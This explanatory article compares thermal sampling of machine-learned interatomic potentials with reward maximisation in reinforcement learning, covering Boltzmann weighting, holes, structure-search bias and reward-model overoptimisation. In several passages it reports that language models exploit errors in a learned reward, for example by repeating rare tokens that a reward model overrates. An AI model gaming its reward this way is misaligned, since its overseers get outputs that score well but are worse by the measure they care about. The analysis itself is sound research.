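# Thermal sampling of learned potentials compared with reward maximisation by reinforcement learning

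## What are learned potentials and learned reward models used for?

A learned potential is a machine-learning model that predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms. Chemists and materials scientists fit it to a set of quantum-mechanical calculations, then use it in place of such calculations in simulations. A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts how much people would like a piece of text. AI developers fit it to a set of human judgements, then use it in place of human raters when training a language model. Each model substitutes for a trusted but resource-intensive reference evaluator, which is a quantum-mechanical calculation for a potential and a human rater for a reward model.

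Neither learned potentials nor learned reward models reproduce their reference evaluators perfectly. A common argument is that this is safer in molecular simulation, because simulation draws samples at a fixed temperature, while reinforcement learning trains a language model to increase its score, and an error in the reward model can raise that score as easily as a better response can. Whether this contrast holds depends on what each practice does at each step.

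### Learned potentials

The usual reference evaluator for a potential is density functional theory (DFT), which computes the energy of a set of atoms from the density of their electrons. An "error" in a potential normally means a departure from DFT, which is itself an approximation, so it may not be a departure from nature. DFT is also slow. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of more than 140 million DFT calculations, on systems of up to 350 atoms, that took billions of processor core-hours, or roughly ten or more core-hours per calculation on average.

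The energy of an arrangement of atoms is a single number, and lower means more stable. Stretching a chemical bond beyond its natural length, for example, raises the energy. *A practical guide to machine learning interatomic potentials* (Jacobs, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) defines a potential as a function that takes the positions and elements of the atoms and returns their total energy. Modellers generally get the forces on the atoms from the same function, as the slope of the energy in each direction. They fit the function by minimising the squared differences between its predictions and the reference energies and forces. Typical errors are a few to tens of meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom, often ten times smaller than those of earlier hand-built formulas.

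Learned potentials are mainly used for molecular dynamics. The program computes the forces on the atoms, moves each atom a tiny distance according to Newton's laws, and repeats. A simulation can need thousands or even millions of these steps, according to *UMA* (Wood, Dzamba and colleagues, 2025), which presents a family of general-purpose potentials from Meta fitted to about half a billion structures. At one hour per DFT calculation, a million steps would take more than a century. One of the small UMA models evaluates a thousand-atom system 24 times a second on an Nvidia H100 processor, so a million steps take about twelve hours. The gap widens with system size because doubling the number of atoms makes DFT roughly eight times slower but a potential only twice as slow.

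Nobody runs a million steps for the sake of the last one. The quantities that chemists read off a simulation, such as how often a molecule folds one way and how often another, are averages over the states it visits, as Tzivrailis, Sotiropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Regularization of Machine Learning Potentials*, point out. At a fixed temperature those states should follow the Boltzmann distribution, in which a state of energy E has weight exp(−E/kT). Here kT is the temperature expressed as an energy, about 0.026 eV at 300 K, so at room temperature a state lying 0.026 eV above another turns up about 37% as often. The partition function, Z, is the sum of all the weights. Dividing by it turns weights into probabilities:

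p(state) = exp(−E/kT) / Z

If two states have weights 3 and 1, Z is 4 and the probabilities are 75% and 25%. A real molecule has far too many arrangements to add up Z directly. Simulation avoids computing the sum by visiting states in proportion to their weights. *On the design space between molecular mechanics and machine learning force fields* (2024) states that computational chemists usually want such samples.

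### Learned reward models

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard way to build a reward model. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then fit a model that gives each response a single score r, under the assumption that

P(rater prefers response 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points to 88%. Adding ten to every score changes no predicted preference, because only the differences between scores matter. Likewise, adding a constant to every energy leaves the Boltzmann distribution unchanged, because the constant cancels when dividing by Z.

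The two reference evaluators, DFT and human raters, differ more than the two models do. DFT with fixed settings gives one energy for a given arrangement of atoms, whereas human raters disagree with each other. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two projects in which pairs of annotators agreed on 68% and 72% of comparisons. Because a judgement depends partly on the rater, a reward model can at best fit the tendency of a group.

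Once the reward model exists, the language model, called the "policy" in this role, writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. A policy gradient method then adjusts the policy's weights so that responses scoring above average become more probable and those scoring below average become less probable. If four responses to a prompt score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the average is 3, so the update favours the fourth, disfavours the first two and does neither for the third. These steps repeat for thousands of batches or more.

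Developers also keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the reference policy. In the classic recipe they charge the policy for moving away from it, and they measure the distance by the KL divergence:

KL = sum over responses y of π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

where π(y) is the probability that the current policy writes y and π_ref(y) is the probability under the reference policy. Take a reference policy that answers "yes" half the time and a trained policy that always does. The divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats, the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Training then aims to maximise

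average reward − β · KL

with the penalty coefficient β setting the price of each nat. (Physics texts often write β for 1/kT, Tzivrailis and colleagues among them. In this formula a large β means a strong pull back towards the reference policy.)

Developers take rewards from models of human taste and also from automatic checkers, such as a program that compares the answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the penalised objective is the same in both cases. The proxy reward is the score that training pushes up, whatever its source. The gold reward is the score that the reference evaluator would give. A long, confident and wrong answer may earn a high proxy reward but a low gold reward.

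Measuring gold reward with people is too expensive to do at scale, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then fitted smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to the labels. They could then compute both gold and proxy reward for any response. When they optimised against a proxy, the gold reward first rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising, which is called overoptimisation. They saw this with policy gradients and also with best-of-n, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without training the policy.

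Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting, which it resembles. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and scores worse on new ones by the same measure, whereas an overoptimised policy scores better on the proxy for both old and new prompts, but the proxy doesn't accurately measure what it stands for.

### Drawing a sample and seeking the maximum

Four states are enough to show the difference between sampling and optimising. States A, B, C and D have energies of 0, 0.03, 0.06 and 0.20 eV. The example uses two temperatures, 300 K (kT = 0.026 eV) and 1,200 K (kT = 0.104 eV).

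| State | Energy (eV) | Weight at 300 K | Probability at 300 K | Weight at 1,200 K | Probability at 1,200 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 1.000 | 70.7% | 1.000 | 40.7% |
| B | 0.03 | 0.315 | 22.3% | 0.749 | 30.5% |
| C | 0.06 | 0.099 | 7.0% | 0.562 | 22.9% |
| D | 0.20 | 0.0005 | 0.03% | 0.146 | 5.9% |
| Sum (Z) | | 1.415 | | 2.457 | |

A search for the lowest energy always returns A, whatever the temperature. Searching for the highest reward is the same kind of task with the sign reversed. A sampler at 300 K returns A about seven times in ten, B or C in most of the other draws, and D about once in 3,000 draws. At 1,200 K, it returns D once in 17 draws. At 30 K, it returns A in 99.999% of draws, so it is effectively a minimiser.

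The same connection shows in the rules that programs follow. One common sampling rule, which Tzivrailis and colleagues use in their work on potentials, updates the atoms' positions like this:

new position = old position − η · (slope of the energy) + √(2η·kT) · (random number)

with η a small step size. The middle term moves the atoms downhill. The last term kicks them in a random direction, harder at higher temperatures, and the balance between the two produces approximately Boltzmann weights. Delete the kick and what remains is ordinary downhill minimisation, which stops at the first minimum it reaches.

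For a language model, sampling means producing many different responses in set proportions, while maximising means finding the one response with the top score. Korbak and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning without a penalty maximises, so its optimum puts all probability on the highest-scoring text, or spreads it over several if they tie. This would happen even if the reward matched human preferences exactly. The loss of variety is therefore a separate problem from the exploitation of errors in the reward, although the two tend to occur together.

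### The case for thermal sampling

If the four-state potential puts B at −0.01 eV instead of the reference value of 0.03 eV, an error of 40 meV, the minimiser switches completely from A to B. In the sampler at 300 K, B rises from 22% to 57% of the draws, but A still makes up 39% and contributes to the averages. If the error runs the other way and puts B at 0.07 eV, the minimiser still returns A, while B's share of the sampler's draws falls to 6%. Errors in A can have the same effect as errors in B. If the potential put A at 0.04 eV and got the rest right, the minimiser would again switch to B. Errors of both signs therefore disturb a sampler, by an amount that depends on their size relative to kT. A minimiser's result changes only when an error makes a different state the lowest, and then it changes completely.

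A thermal simulation visits each state in proportion to its weight, and its update rule does not depend on the gap between the potential and DFT. Most of the weight lies on ordinary structures near equilibrium, where training data are also plentiful. A policy gradient, by contrast, raises the probability of any response that scores above average, whether the response is good or merely overrated. Overrated responses therefore become more common in later batches, and the policy drifts towards text unlike anything the raters compared, where the reward model has less relevant training data. Lambert calls reinforcement learning "a very strong optimizer" and gives examples of the results, including policies that repeat rare tokens because the reward model happens to score them highly.

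A proxy reward can look sound before it is optimised and still fail this way. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses, whose true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The model initially writes each of the first two 49% of the time and the worst one 2% of the time. The reward combines true acceptability with a spurious score that favours the worst response so strongly that it receives the highest reward. Because the model rarely writes that response, reward still correlates positively with acceptability over its initial outputs, but a model that maximised the reward would write only the worst response.

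Chemists' practice gives some support to the argument that ordinary molecular dynamics does not steer towards errors in a learned potential. *Differentiable sampling of molecular geometries with uncertainty-based adversarial attacks* (2021) starts from a toy energy surface with two valleys and fits a committee of neural networks to data from only one of them. The fitted potential has a single valley, and molecular dynamics run on it could not reproduce the true surface. The paper's remedy is to search for points that maximise an adversarial loss, calculate their true energies and refit the networks. Such a search would hardly be needed if ordinary dynamics already steered towards errors. This support is indirect, because dynamics may still run into errors, only more slowly than a purpose-built search, and missing the second valley was itself an error. The argument also assumes that the potential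 has no holes (regions where an unphysical structure gets far too low an energy) deep enough to draw in thermal weight.

Two facts complicate the comparison, the first being that chemists also optimise. Wood and colleagues list relaxation among the standard uses of a potential, in which the program moves the atoms along the forces to lower the energy until they settle. Structure search looks for the lowest-energy arrangement among many candidates. Both minimise a learned energy, and according to the argument, the same kind of optimisation causes the problems in reinforcement learning.

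The penalty is the other complication. Korbak and colleagues show that the exact optimum of the penalised objective gives each response a probability of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. This is a Boltzmann distribution in which reward is negative energy, β replaces kT, and the reference policy gives each response a starting weight. In theory, then, the goal of penalised reinforcement learning is a policy that samples from this distribution. It is less clear how much this matters in practice, partly because the penalty is no longer universal. Lambert reports that many training set-ups for reasoning models now switch it off. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds that where developers keep the penalty, it limits how far the policy can move but does not correct the proxy's errors.

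## Does molecular dynamics seek out the errors of its potential?

The update rule contains no term for the gap between the learned potential and DFT, which is the basis of the case for thermal sampling, but the distribution sampled over many steps does depend on that gap. States whose energy the potential sets too low gain weight exponentially with the size of the error, provided the run is long enough to reach them.

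### One step of Langevin dynamics

To hold a simulation at a fixed temperature, chemists add a thermostat, which passes energy to and from the atoms much as a surrounding liquid would. The Langevin thermostat is a standard choice. Ananth and Yue (2026), in *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials*, write it with all masses set to one. Over a short time dt, the positions x and velocities v change by

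change in x = v · dt

change in v = F(x) · dt − γ · v · dt + √(2γ · kT · dt) · (random number)

Here F is the force from the learned potential at the atoms' current positions. Friction of strength γ slows each atom in proportion to its speed, and a kick pushes it in a random direction. The factor 2γ·kT sets the size of the kicks so that the energy they add balances the energy friction removes at the chosen temperature. When friction is very strong, the velocity drops out of the equation, leaving the simpler rule of the previous section, a step downhill plus a kick.

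The simpler rule shows why the outcome is a Boltzmann distribution. Picture many copies of the simulation spread along one coordinate with density p. The force carries copies downhill, a flow of −p · (slope of E). The kicks spread copies from crowded places into empty ones, a flow of −kT · (slope of p). The density stops changing when the two flows cancel, which requires

(slope of p) / p = −(slope of E) / kT

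and the density with this property is p ∝ exp(−E/kT). The E in this derivation is whatever energy supplied the force, so it is the learned one, and the DFT energy never enters. Ananth and Yue state the general result for the full equations: under mild conditions there is exactly one stationary distribution, and long averages converge to averages over it. Apart from small errors due to the finite step, a long enough run therefore samples the learned potential's Boltzmann distribution, whatever the quality of the potential.

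### From errors in energy to errors in probability

Let δ(x) be the learned energy of a state minus its DFT energy, so that a negative δ means an energy that is too low. Dividing the learned Boltzmann distribution by the DFT one gives

p_learned(x) / p_DFT(x) = exp(−δ(x)/kT) / ⟨exp(−δ/kT)⟩

where the angle brackets stand for an average over the DFT distribution. A constant error cancels, as before, so only differences in error between states matter. A state that the potential places 0.1 eV too low, relative to the rest, gains a factor of 48 in relative weight at 300 K, and a state placed 0.1 eV too high loses the same factor. At 1,000 K the factor is only 3.2.

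Current potentials make errors large enough to matter on this scale. Eastman, Pretti and Markland (2026), in *Accuracy and Efficiency Benchmarks of Pretrained Machine Learning Potentials for Molecular Simulations*, compared 15 pretrained potentials with DFT on 800 molecules and molecular pairs, most of them in ten different shapes. The average error in the energy differences between shapes of the same molecule ranged from 0.023 eV for the largest UMA model to 0.16 eV for the small MACE-OFF23(S). At 300 K, an error of 0.023 eV distorts the ratio of two populations by a factor of 2.4, and an error of 0.16 eV distorts it by a factor of about 500. These factors overstate the distortion if the test shapes are more strained than those sampled in a room-temperature simulation.

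For an average, the distortion takes a simple form. Let A be any property of a state, such as the length of a bond. Its average under the learned potential is exactly

⟨A⟩_learned = ⟨A · exp(−δ/kT)⟩ / ⟨exp(−δ/kT)⟩

Chemists call this reweighting, and *Hybrid ab initio and empirical machine learning models* (2025) uses it to fit potentials to measured averages. When δ is small compared with kT, exp(−δ/kT) is close to 1 − δ/kT, and the expression reduces to

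⟨A⟩_learned ≈ ⟨A⟩_DFT − Cov(A, δ) / kT

To first order, an error that is uncorrelated with A does not change the average of A. In the four-state example, the first-order formula is accurate for a small error but not for a large one. State B held 22.3% of the weight at 300 K. If the potential puts B 4 meV too low, the formula gives 25.0% and the exact answer is 25.1%. The 40 meV error in the previous section raised B to 57%, but the formula gives only 49%.

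The covariance has a longer history in this field. *Uncertainty estimation for molecular dynamics and sampling* (2020) propagated the uncertainty of a potential to thermal averages. In *Stability-Aware Training of Machine Learning Force Fields with Differentiable Boltzmann Estimators*, Raja, Amin and colleagues (2024) used a covariance of the same form to calculate how an average changes with the potential's parameters, and noted that the estimator is related to the policy gradients of reinforcement learning.

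The formula also partly answers whether sampling favours errors. If A is δ itself, the covariance becomes the variance of δ, so the average error over the states that the simulation visits is lower than the average over the DFT distribution by about Var(δ)/kT. Because a variance is never negative, and higher-order terms change the size of the shift but not its sign, thermal sampling always favours energies that are too low. If the errors have a standard deviation of 20 meV, the shift is about 15 meV at 300 K and under 5 meV at 1,000 K.

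Small errors per atom can still add up to a large δ. Suppose that a potential is accurate within each of two crystal structures but sets one of them 1 meV per atom too low. With 1,000 atoms that is 1 eV in total, which multiplies the structure's relative weight at 300 K by about 6 × 10¹⁶. To first order, as *A thermodynamic correction layer for machine learning interatomic potentials* (2026) sets out, a change of potential shifts the free-energy difference between two phases by the difference in its average effect on their energies. (The free energy of a phase is −kT times the logarithm of the phase's total weight.)

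*Machine-learned potentials for iron oxides at extreme conditions* (2026) reports such first-order errors for 304 simulated states. At temperatures that matched the training runs, median errors were roughly 1 to 3 meV per atom. The B8 form of FeO had much larger errors, with a median of −43.1 meV per atom with one potential and −7.6 meV per atom with another that the same project built for higher temperatures. If two phases differ in entropy by one Boltzmann constant per atom, an error of 2 meV per atom moves the transition between them by about 23 K, and an error of 43 meV per atom moves it by about 500 K.

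These problems are guaranteed to be small if the potential's error is small enough in every possible state, but that condition is hard to meet. Ananth and Yue prove that if |δ| is below some ε in every state, the total variation distance between the two distributions (the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of states) is at most 1 − exp(−2ε/kT). At 300 K, an ε of 5 meV limits this distance to 32%. But ε applies to the energy of the whole system, and at typical errors per atom, the bound for a hundred atoms is too close to 100% to be useful.

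Their second guarantee requires weaker assumptions. The learned energy must be accurate on the states that carry nearly all the DFT weight, and elsewhere it must never fall far below the DFT energy. Energies that are much too high in remote regions have almost no effect on the equilibrium distribution, because those regions have almost no DFT weight.

### Force errors and the direction of motion

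A simulation reaches its learned equilibrium by moving atoms, and force errors drive the difference. Take a run without a thermostat. The learned total energy stays constant, while the total energy according to the reference changes at the rate

rate of change = sum over atoms of v · (F_learned − F_reference)

Kang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *The energetics of force errors in machine-learned molecular dynamics*, call the accumulated change residual work. Only the part of a force error along an atom's motion contributes to it, so an error at right angles to the motion adds nothing, however large it is.

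They tested this on a 474-atom model of the interface between lithium metal and a battery electrolyte. They corrected the potential so that its forces matched the reference exactly at the start, then launched two runs from the same structure with the same total kinetic energy but with the atoms moving in different directions. After 0.25 femtoseconds, the largest force error on any atom was 11.6% higher in the second run (0.0670 against 0.0600 eV/Å), but that run had accumulated 36.1% less work (1.636 against 2.562 meV). The same reversal occurred at a second structure. In a 1-femtosecond run there, the carbon atom with the largest force error supplied only 1.22% of the total work and ranked seventeenth among the atoms. Force error on a test set alone is therefore a poor predictor of how far a run will drift in reference energy.

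The lithium runs are far too short to test thermal averages, but residual work can be calculated the same way for longer runs. Over any stretch of simulation it equals δ at the start minus δ at the end, so it is positive whenever the atoms end up where the potential is more of an underestimate than where they began. If many thermostatted runs start from the DFT distribution and settle into the learned one, they accumulate on average about Var(δ)/kT of residual work, the same 15 meV as in the example above. This net drift towards underestimated states stops at equilibrium, where the average rate of residual work is zero because the velocities point along the force error as often as against it.

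### Holes

The drift is modest when errors are modest, but it can be large when the potential has holes, which are deep, unphysical minima in the fitted energy. *Regularised Atomic Body-Ordered Permutation-Invariant Polynomials for the Construction of Interatomic Potentials* (van der Oord, Csányi and colleagues, 2019) recalls that chemists who fitted energies for small molecules knew long ago that flexible functions fail badly when atoms come close together. *Hyperactive Learning for Data-Driven Interatomic Potentials* (van der Oord, Sachs and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard account, in which holes form in regions that lack training data.

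Two atoms that nearly overlap have an enormous true energy, so DFT simulations practically never produce such configurations, and training sets drawn from those simulations lack them. Yuan and Head-Gordon (2025), in *Teachers that teach the irrelevant*, observe that a potential with no information about a region tends to predict an ordinary, low energy there. Errors in unphysical regions therefore tend to be harmful, because the prediction is far below the true energy and δ is large and negative.

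Whether a hole matters at equilibrium depends on its depth and its volume. If it takes up a fraction f of the volume of ordinary configurations and lies D below their typical energy, its weight relative to theirs is roughly

f · exp(D/kT)

Take a tiny hole, with f = 10⁻¹².

| Depth of the hole | Relative weight at 300 K | Relative weight at 1,000 K |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 eV | 0.00025 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
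| 1.0 eV | 60,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2.4 eV | 2 × 10²⁸ | 1.2 |

At 300 K, the shallowest of these holes would account for one sample in 4,000. A hole twice as deep would leave only about one sample in 60,000 with a physical structure. The hole and the ordinary region have equal weight at a depth of kT · ln(10¹²), which is about 0.71 eV at 300 K and 2.4 eV at 1,000 K. At 300 K, every further 0.06 eV of depth multiplies the hole's weight by ten, so most holes either have a negligible effect or dominate the samples.

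*Benchmarking empirical and machine-learned interatomic potentials using phase diagram predictions for Lead* (2026) minimised the energy of hot structures under one learned potential. Many of the resulting structures contained atoms only 1.3 to 1.7 Å apart, which is unphysical for lead. Nested sampling, which works down from high energies and measures the configuration volume at each level, never found such structures. The paper concludes that the holes in the potential that produce them have a very small volume and no thermodynamic relevance.

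Theory does not guarantee that this is the usual case. Ananth and Yue take a well-behaved energy and add a smooth, wide well just outside the region that the true distribution occupies. A well only a few kT per atom deep captures nearly all the equilibrium weight. Yet the average error over the true distribution shrinks exponentially as the system grows, so ordinary test errors would not reveal the well. This is a worst case, and they say it does not show how often trained potentials behave this way.

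### What a finite run visits

Equilibrium weights describe an infinitely long run, but what a finite run samples also depends on waiting times. If the atoms reach a new arrangement every 10⁻¹³ seconds, about one vibration, and no barrier surrounds the 1 eV hole, then at 300 K they take about 10¹² tries, or 0.1 seconds, to find it. A run of one nanosecond makes only 10,000 tries, so its chance of finding the hole is about one in 100 million. Once inside, the atoms need a fluctuation of 1 eV to escape, which takes about 6,000 seconds. Escaping therefore takes about 60,000 times as long as finding the hole, which matches the ratio of the equilibrium weights.

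A short run that starts from a physical structure can miss a hole that holds 99.998% of the equilibrium weight, because the run has not equilibrated. A barrier of 0.5 eV around the hole multiplies the waiting time at 300 K by a further 250 million. Methods that push a simulation over barriers make it more likely to enter the hole.

Many actual holes are much easier to enter than this one. They involve a single pair of atoms or a single molecule, so a large system has thousands of places where it can enter one. Tai, Ogbebor and Freitas (2026), in *Stable Machine Learning Potentials for Liquid Metals via Dataset Engineering*, fitted a potential to snapshots of quantum-mechanical simulations of liquid copper at up to 2,500 K. Simulations of the solid, and of the liquid near its melting point of 1,358 K, stayed stable, but hotter ones crashed partway through. At 2,500 K every run eventually failed,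 and the time to failure was roughly inversely proportional to the number of atoms. Tai and colleagues' explanation is that each collision has a small chance of producing an arrangement that the potential cannot handle, and that the number of collisions grows with both the number of atoms and the simulated time.

That pattern suggests that the simulation encounters errors without being steered towards them. In their account, the risk per collision stays the same throughout the run, whereas policy-gradient updates make overrated responses steadily more common.

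The copper results are consistent with the table, which shows that heat makes a hole less important at equilibrium, because a crash depends on whether the simulation reaches the hole at all. Hot atoms collide harder and come closer together, at distances for which the training set had no examples. When Tai and colleagues trained instead on crystals with randomly displaced atoms, potentials trained on small displacements failed above about 800 K, and those trained on somewhat larger ones failed above about 2,000 K. With still larger displacements, they saw no failure at any temperature they tried.

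Thermal motion can reach a hole in the potential quickly, even in small molecules and at moderate temperatures. Yuan and Head-Gordon simulated aspirin at 500 K with a potential fitted in the usual way, and bonds broke within tens of picoseconds, although this is energetically impossible at that temperature. More training data lowered the test error but did not make the runs much more stable. In liquid water, they traced the failure to a hole for single molecules whose angle opened beyond 150° (the normal angle is about 105°). A molecule would fall into this nearly straight shape, take up more room and collide with a neighbour, and the run failed within tens of picoseconds. After they pretrained the potential on approximate, quickly computed energies that covered strained shapes of a single molecule, the simulation remained stable for the full 100 picoseconds.

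Crashes are easy to notice, but Raja and colleagues point out that a simulation can also linger in unphysical states and return a biased average. Yuan and Head-Gordon give an example from hydrogen combustion, the reaction in which HO₂ splits into H and O₂. They used metadynamics, which adds energy to states already visited to push the system into others. Their conventionally fitted potential predicted that breaking the O₂ bond took little energy. The simulation therefore counted many impossible arrangements as products, which gave the product side a large but false entropy and distorted the free-energy surface. An earlier dataset, with 46,182 further DFT calculations from 50 rounds of retraining, improved the surface but did not fully remove the artefact.

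Learned potentials can also fail as the system gets larger. Ananth and Yue trained neural networks on an idealised argon crystal at 30 K, for which the exact distribution is known, and ran each for 25 nanoseconds. With up to 96 atoms, the mean-square displacement of the atoms was within about 1% of the exact value. With 112 atoms it was 8.9 times too large, and with 128 atoms 641 times, because the atoms had left the crystal. The force error on test configurations stayed tiny throughout, and increasing the training set from 80,000 to 500,000 configurations did not help at 128 atoms. These networks deliberately lacked the built-in symmetries and short range of standard potentials, so the sizes at which they failed do not carry over to those potentials. Adding a steep energy wall outside the region of the training data brought the displacement at 128 atoms back to 1.02 times the exact value.

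Developers of ordinary potentials have a version of that wall. Jacobs and colleagues describe how several training packages can add a repulsive term that keeps atoms from behaving unphysically at close range. This solves only part of the problem. Yuan and Head-Gordon found the term ineffective for aspirin because it acts only at extremely short distances, and the angle of a water molecule can open too far without any two atoms touching.

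Trapping can also occur when the equilibrium is nearly right. In another of Ananth and Yue's demonstrations, a 32-atom crystal has an extra, stiffer basin away from the correct one, and the run starts inside it. The atoms stay there and vibrate too little, with a mean-square displacement of 0.0045 Å² instead of the correct 0.0180 Å². The heat capacity still matches the correct simulation because it does not depend on stiffness for ideal springs, so a chemist who checked only the heat capacity would miss the error.

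### False minima and false maxima

Holes are one kind of false minimum. Potentials also have false maxima, where the learned energy is too high, and these cause a different failure. Morrow, Gardner and Deringer (2022), in *How to validate machine-learned interatomic potentials*, illustrated both errors by simulating the compression of disordered silicon. In the correct simulation, the silicon collapses and then crystallises into a form in which each atom has eight neighbours. With an older, hand-built potential, it stayed close to its low-density form, which they attribute to a false maximum blocking the collapse. With a faulty candidate for a learned potential, it formed a disordered structure with ten or more neighbours per atom and stayed there.

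Thermal sampling also reveals false minima more readily than false maxima. A run that falls into a false minimum samples structures that the potential gets wrong, and a single DFT calculation on one of them exposes the error. If a false maximum blocks a run, the run contains no such structures to check. Reweighting cannot correct the average either, because it only adjusts the weights of states the run has visited.

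False minima are common in current potentials. In *Global properties of the energy landscape*, Cărare, Thiemann and colleagues (2025) mapped the minima of six small molecules under several leading potentials and found unphysical minima in every potential. Adding training data from reaction paths improved the energies at the true minima but increased the number of false ones. An ordinary low-temperature simulation may never reach the false minima, because energy barriers keep it near its starting structure. Cărare and colleagues warn that these minima could carry significant weight in methods designed to cross barriers.

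Some false minima have barriers so low that thermal motion easily crosses them. Liu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Local topology hallucinations in universal machine-learned interatomic potentials*, examined minima that three widely used potentials predict for crystals, and relaxed ten of them again with DFT. Nine ended in a minimum that was already known. For the compound LiGe₂S, the MACE potential has two minima where DFT has one, and the barrier between them is 12 meV per atom. That is 48 meV for the four-atom cell they used, less than 2 kT at room temperature. A thermal simulation of the cell would cross the barrier repeatedly and average over both minima, so the error would appear as a slightly wrong mean structure and not as a second material.

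## Why does structure search find errors that thermal sampling misses?

Liu and colleagues warn that a structure search on the MACE potential would list its two minima for LiGe₂S as two forms of the compound, because a search reports the minima and not an average over them. Chemists use structure search to predict which crystal a compound forms, or how atoms rearrange on a surface. A search on a learned potential optimises against a learned model, so it resembles reward maximisation more closely than molecular dynamics does.

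### How a search works

All the common structure search methods relax structures to a nearby energy minimum, but they choose the starting points differently. The choice matters because the number of minima grows exponentially with the number of atoms (Hessmann, Schütt and colleagues, 2024, *Accelerating crystal structure search through active learning with neural networks*).

Random structure search places the atoms at random, relaxes them, records the minimum and starts again. Basin hopping starts from the last accepted minimum, displaces the atoms at random and relaxes them again. It always accepts a lower minimum, and accepts one that is higher by ΔE with probability exp(−ΔE/kT). Pitfield, Christiansen and Hammer (2025), in *Active Δ-learning with universal potentials for global structure optimization*, displaced atoms by up to 3 Å and set kT to 0.15 eV, so their program had a 37% chance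 of accepting a minimum that was 0.15 eV higher.

Evolutionary search works on a population of structures. In *Performance of universal machine learning potentials in global optimization*, Marcial, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) started from 100 random structures and evolved them for 100 generations. They made 60% of new structures by combining two parents, 20% by altering one parent and 20% at random. One run relaxed about 10,000 structures with the learned potential. They then selected distinct minima close in energy to the best one, at first within 20 meV per atom, and relaxed these again with DFT.

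### Choosing the lowest of many predictions

The ranking step favours structures whose energy the potential underestimates. Suppose that 10,000 structures all have the same DFT energy, and that the potential's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20 meV per atom. The structure with the lowest learned energy is then, on average, 77 meV per atom too low. With only 100 structures, the figure is 50 meV. (Best-of-n makes the same choice among a language model's responses, with the sign reversed.)

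Real candidates differ in their DFT energies, and this weakens the effect. If the DFT energies are normally distributed with standard deviation τ and the errors with standard deviation σ, the expected error of the winner is

−z · σ² / √(σ² + τ²)

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the lowest of the candidates typically lies below the mean, about 2.5 for 100 candidates and 3.9 for 10,000. With τ at 100 meV per atom and σ still at 20, the winner of 10,000 is about 15 meV per atom too low. That is tolerable if DFT rechecks everything within 20 meV of the best, but not if the search simply reports its winner.

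Rare, large errors do more harm than this formula suggests. If one relaxation in 1,000 ends in a hole 1 eV per atom below the average candidate, a run of 10,000 relaxations will find about ten such structures, and the chance of finding none is about 0.005%. The best genuine candidate in this example lies only about 0.39 eV below the average, so the lowest-energy structure found is almost always a hole.

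A good score on test data does not rule out such errors. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model of a treatment's effect that is accurate, stable and calibrated on data from randomised treatments. The treatment that the model rates highest has no benefit, although its predicted benefit can be arbitrarily large. Optimising the treatment shifts the data to a region where the model performs much worse.

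Relaxation adds a bias of its own, even with a single candidate. If a structure already relaxed with DFT is relaxed again with the learned potential, the learned energy can only fall, while the DFT energy can only rise as long as the atoms stay in the same energy valley. The learned energy minus the DFT energy must therefore fall or, at best, stay the same. For a bond with a stiffness of 5 eV/Å² whose learned minimum is 0.05 Å from the DFT minimum, the learned energy falls by about 6 meV and the DFT energy rises by about the same amount.

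*Energy Underprediction from Symmetry in Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) reports this bias in all nine leading potentials it tested, even though DFT had already relaxed every input crystal and over 90% of the crystals were in the training data. The paper traces the problem to imprecise energies, made worse by force errors that push the atoms away from the correct structure.

Lists of candidate materials show signs of the same selection. *Matbench Discovery* (2023) is a benchmark that ranks crystals by predicted stability and counts how many of the top picks are stable according to DFT. For models trained on energies alone, the stable share fell to 0.6 or less within the first 5,000 picks. For many of these models it then recovered slightly between the 5,000th and the 30,000th pick, so the picks there were more reliable than many of those near the top. This pattern would be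 expected if the lowest predictions included an excess of underestimates. The paper suggests that the training set contained too many stable materials, which led the models to predict low energies even for unstable arrangements. This is compatible with a selection effect, because ranking moves such underestimates to the top.

Errors in a learned potential can change which structure a full search finds as the lowest in energy. Pitfield and colleagues searched exhaustively for the lowest-energy clusters of silver sulfide, from 12 to 36 atoms, with three universal potentials (ones that cover most of the periodic table). In 9 of the 15 combinations of potential and cluster size, the learned minimum relaxed to a structure other than the DFT minimum. For the largest cluster, all three potentials were wrong by about 1 eV or more in total energy. *CrystalFormer-CSP* (2025) reports that when its predicted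 crystal did not match the known one, the prediction sometimes had the lower learned energy. In those cases, a longer search on the same potential would not have fixed the result, because the known crystal was not the potential's lowest-energy structure.

Structure search does not always find a damaging error in a learned potential. Marcial and colleagues used 12 potentials to search for the ground states of 12 inorganic compounds, and found performance that ranged from close to DFT quality to essentially useless. Most of the successful potentials ranked the true ground state first in their shortlists. The best three differed from their reference method by no more than different versions of DFT differ from each other. Each run included thousands of relaxations, so damaging errors had many chances to appear.

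### Why small volume gives no protection

At a finite temperature, thermal sampling rarely visits a narrow hole in the learned potential unless the hole is very deep, which offsets its small volume. Structure search does not need this depth, because it relaxes every starting point to the bottom of the valley below it and ranks the results regardless of width.

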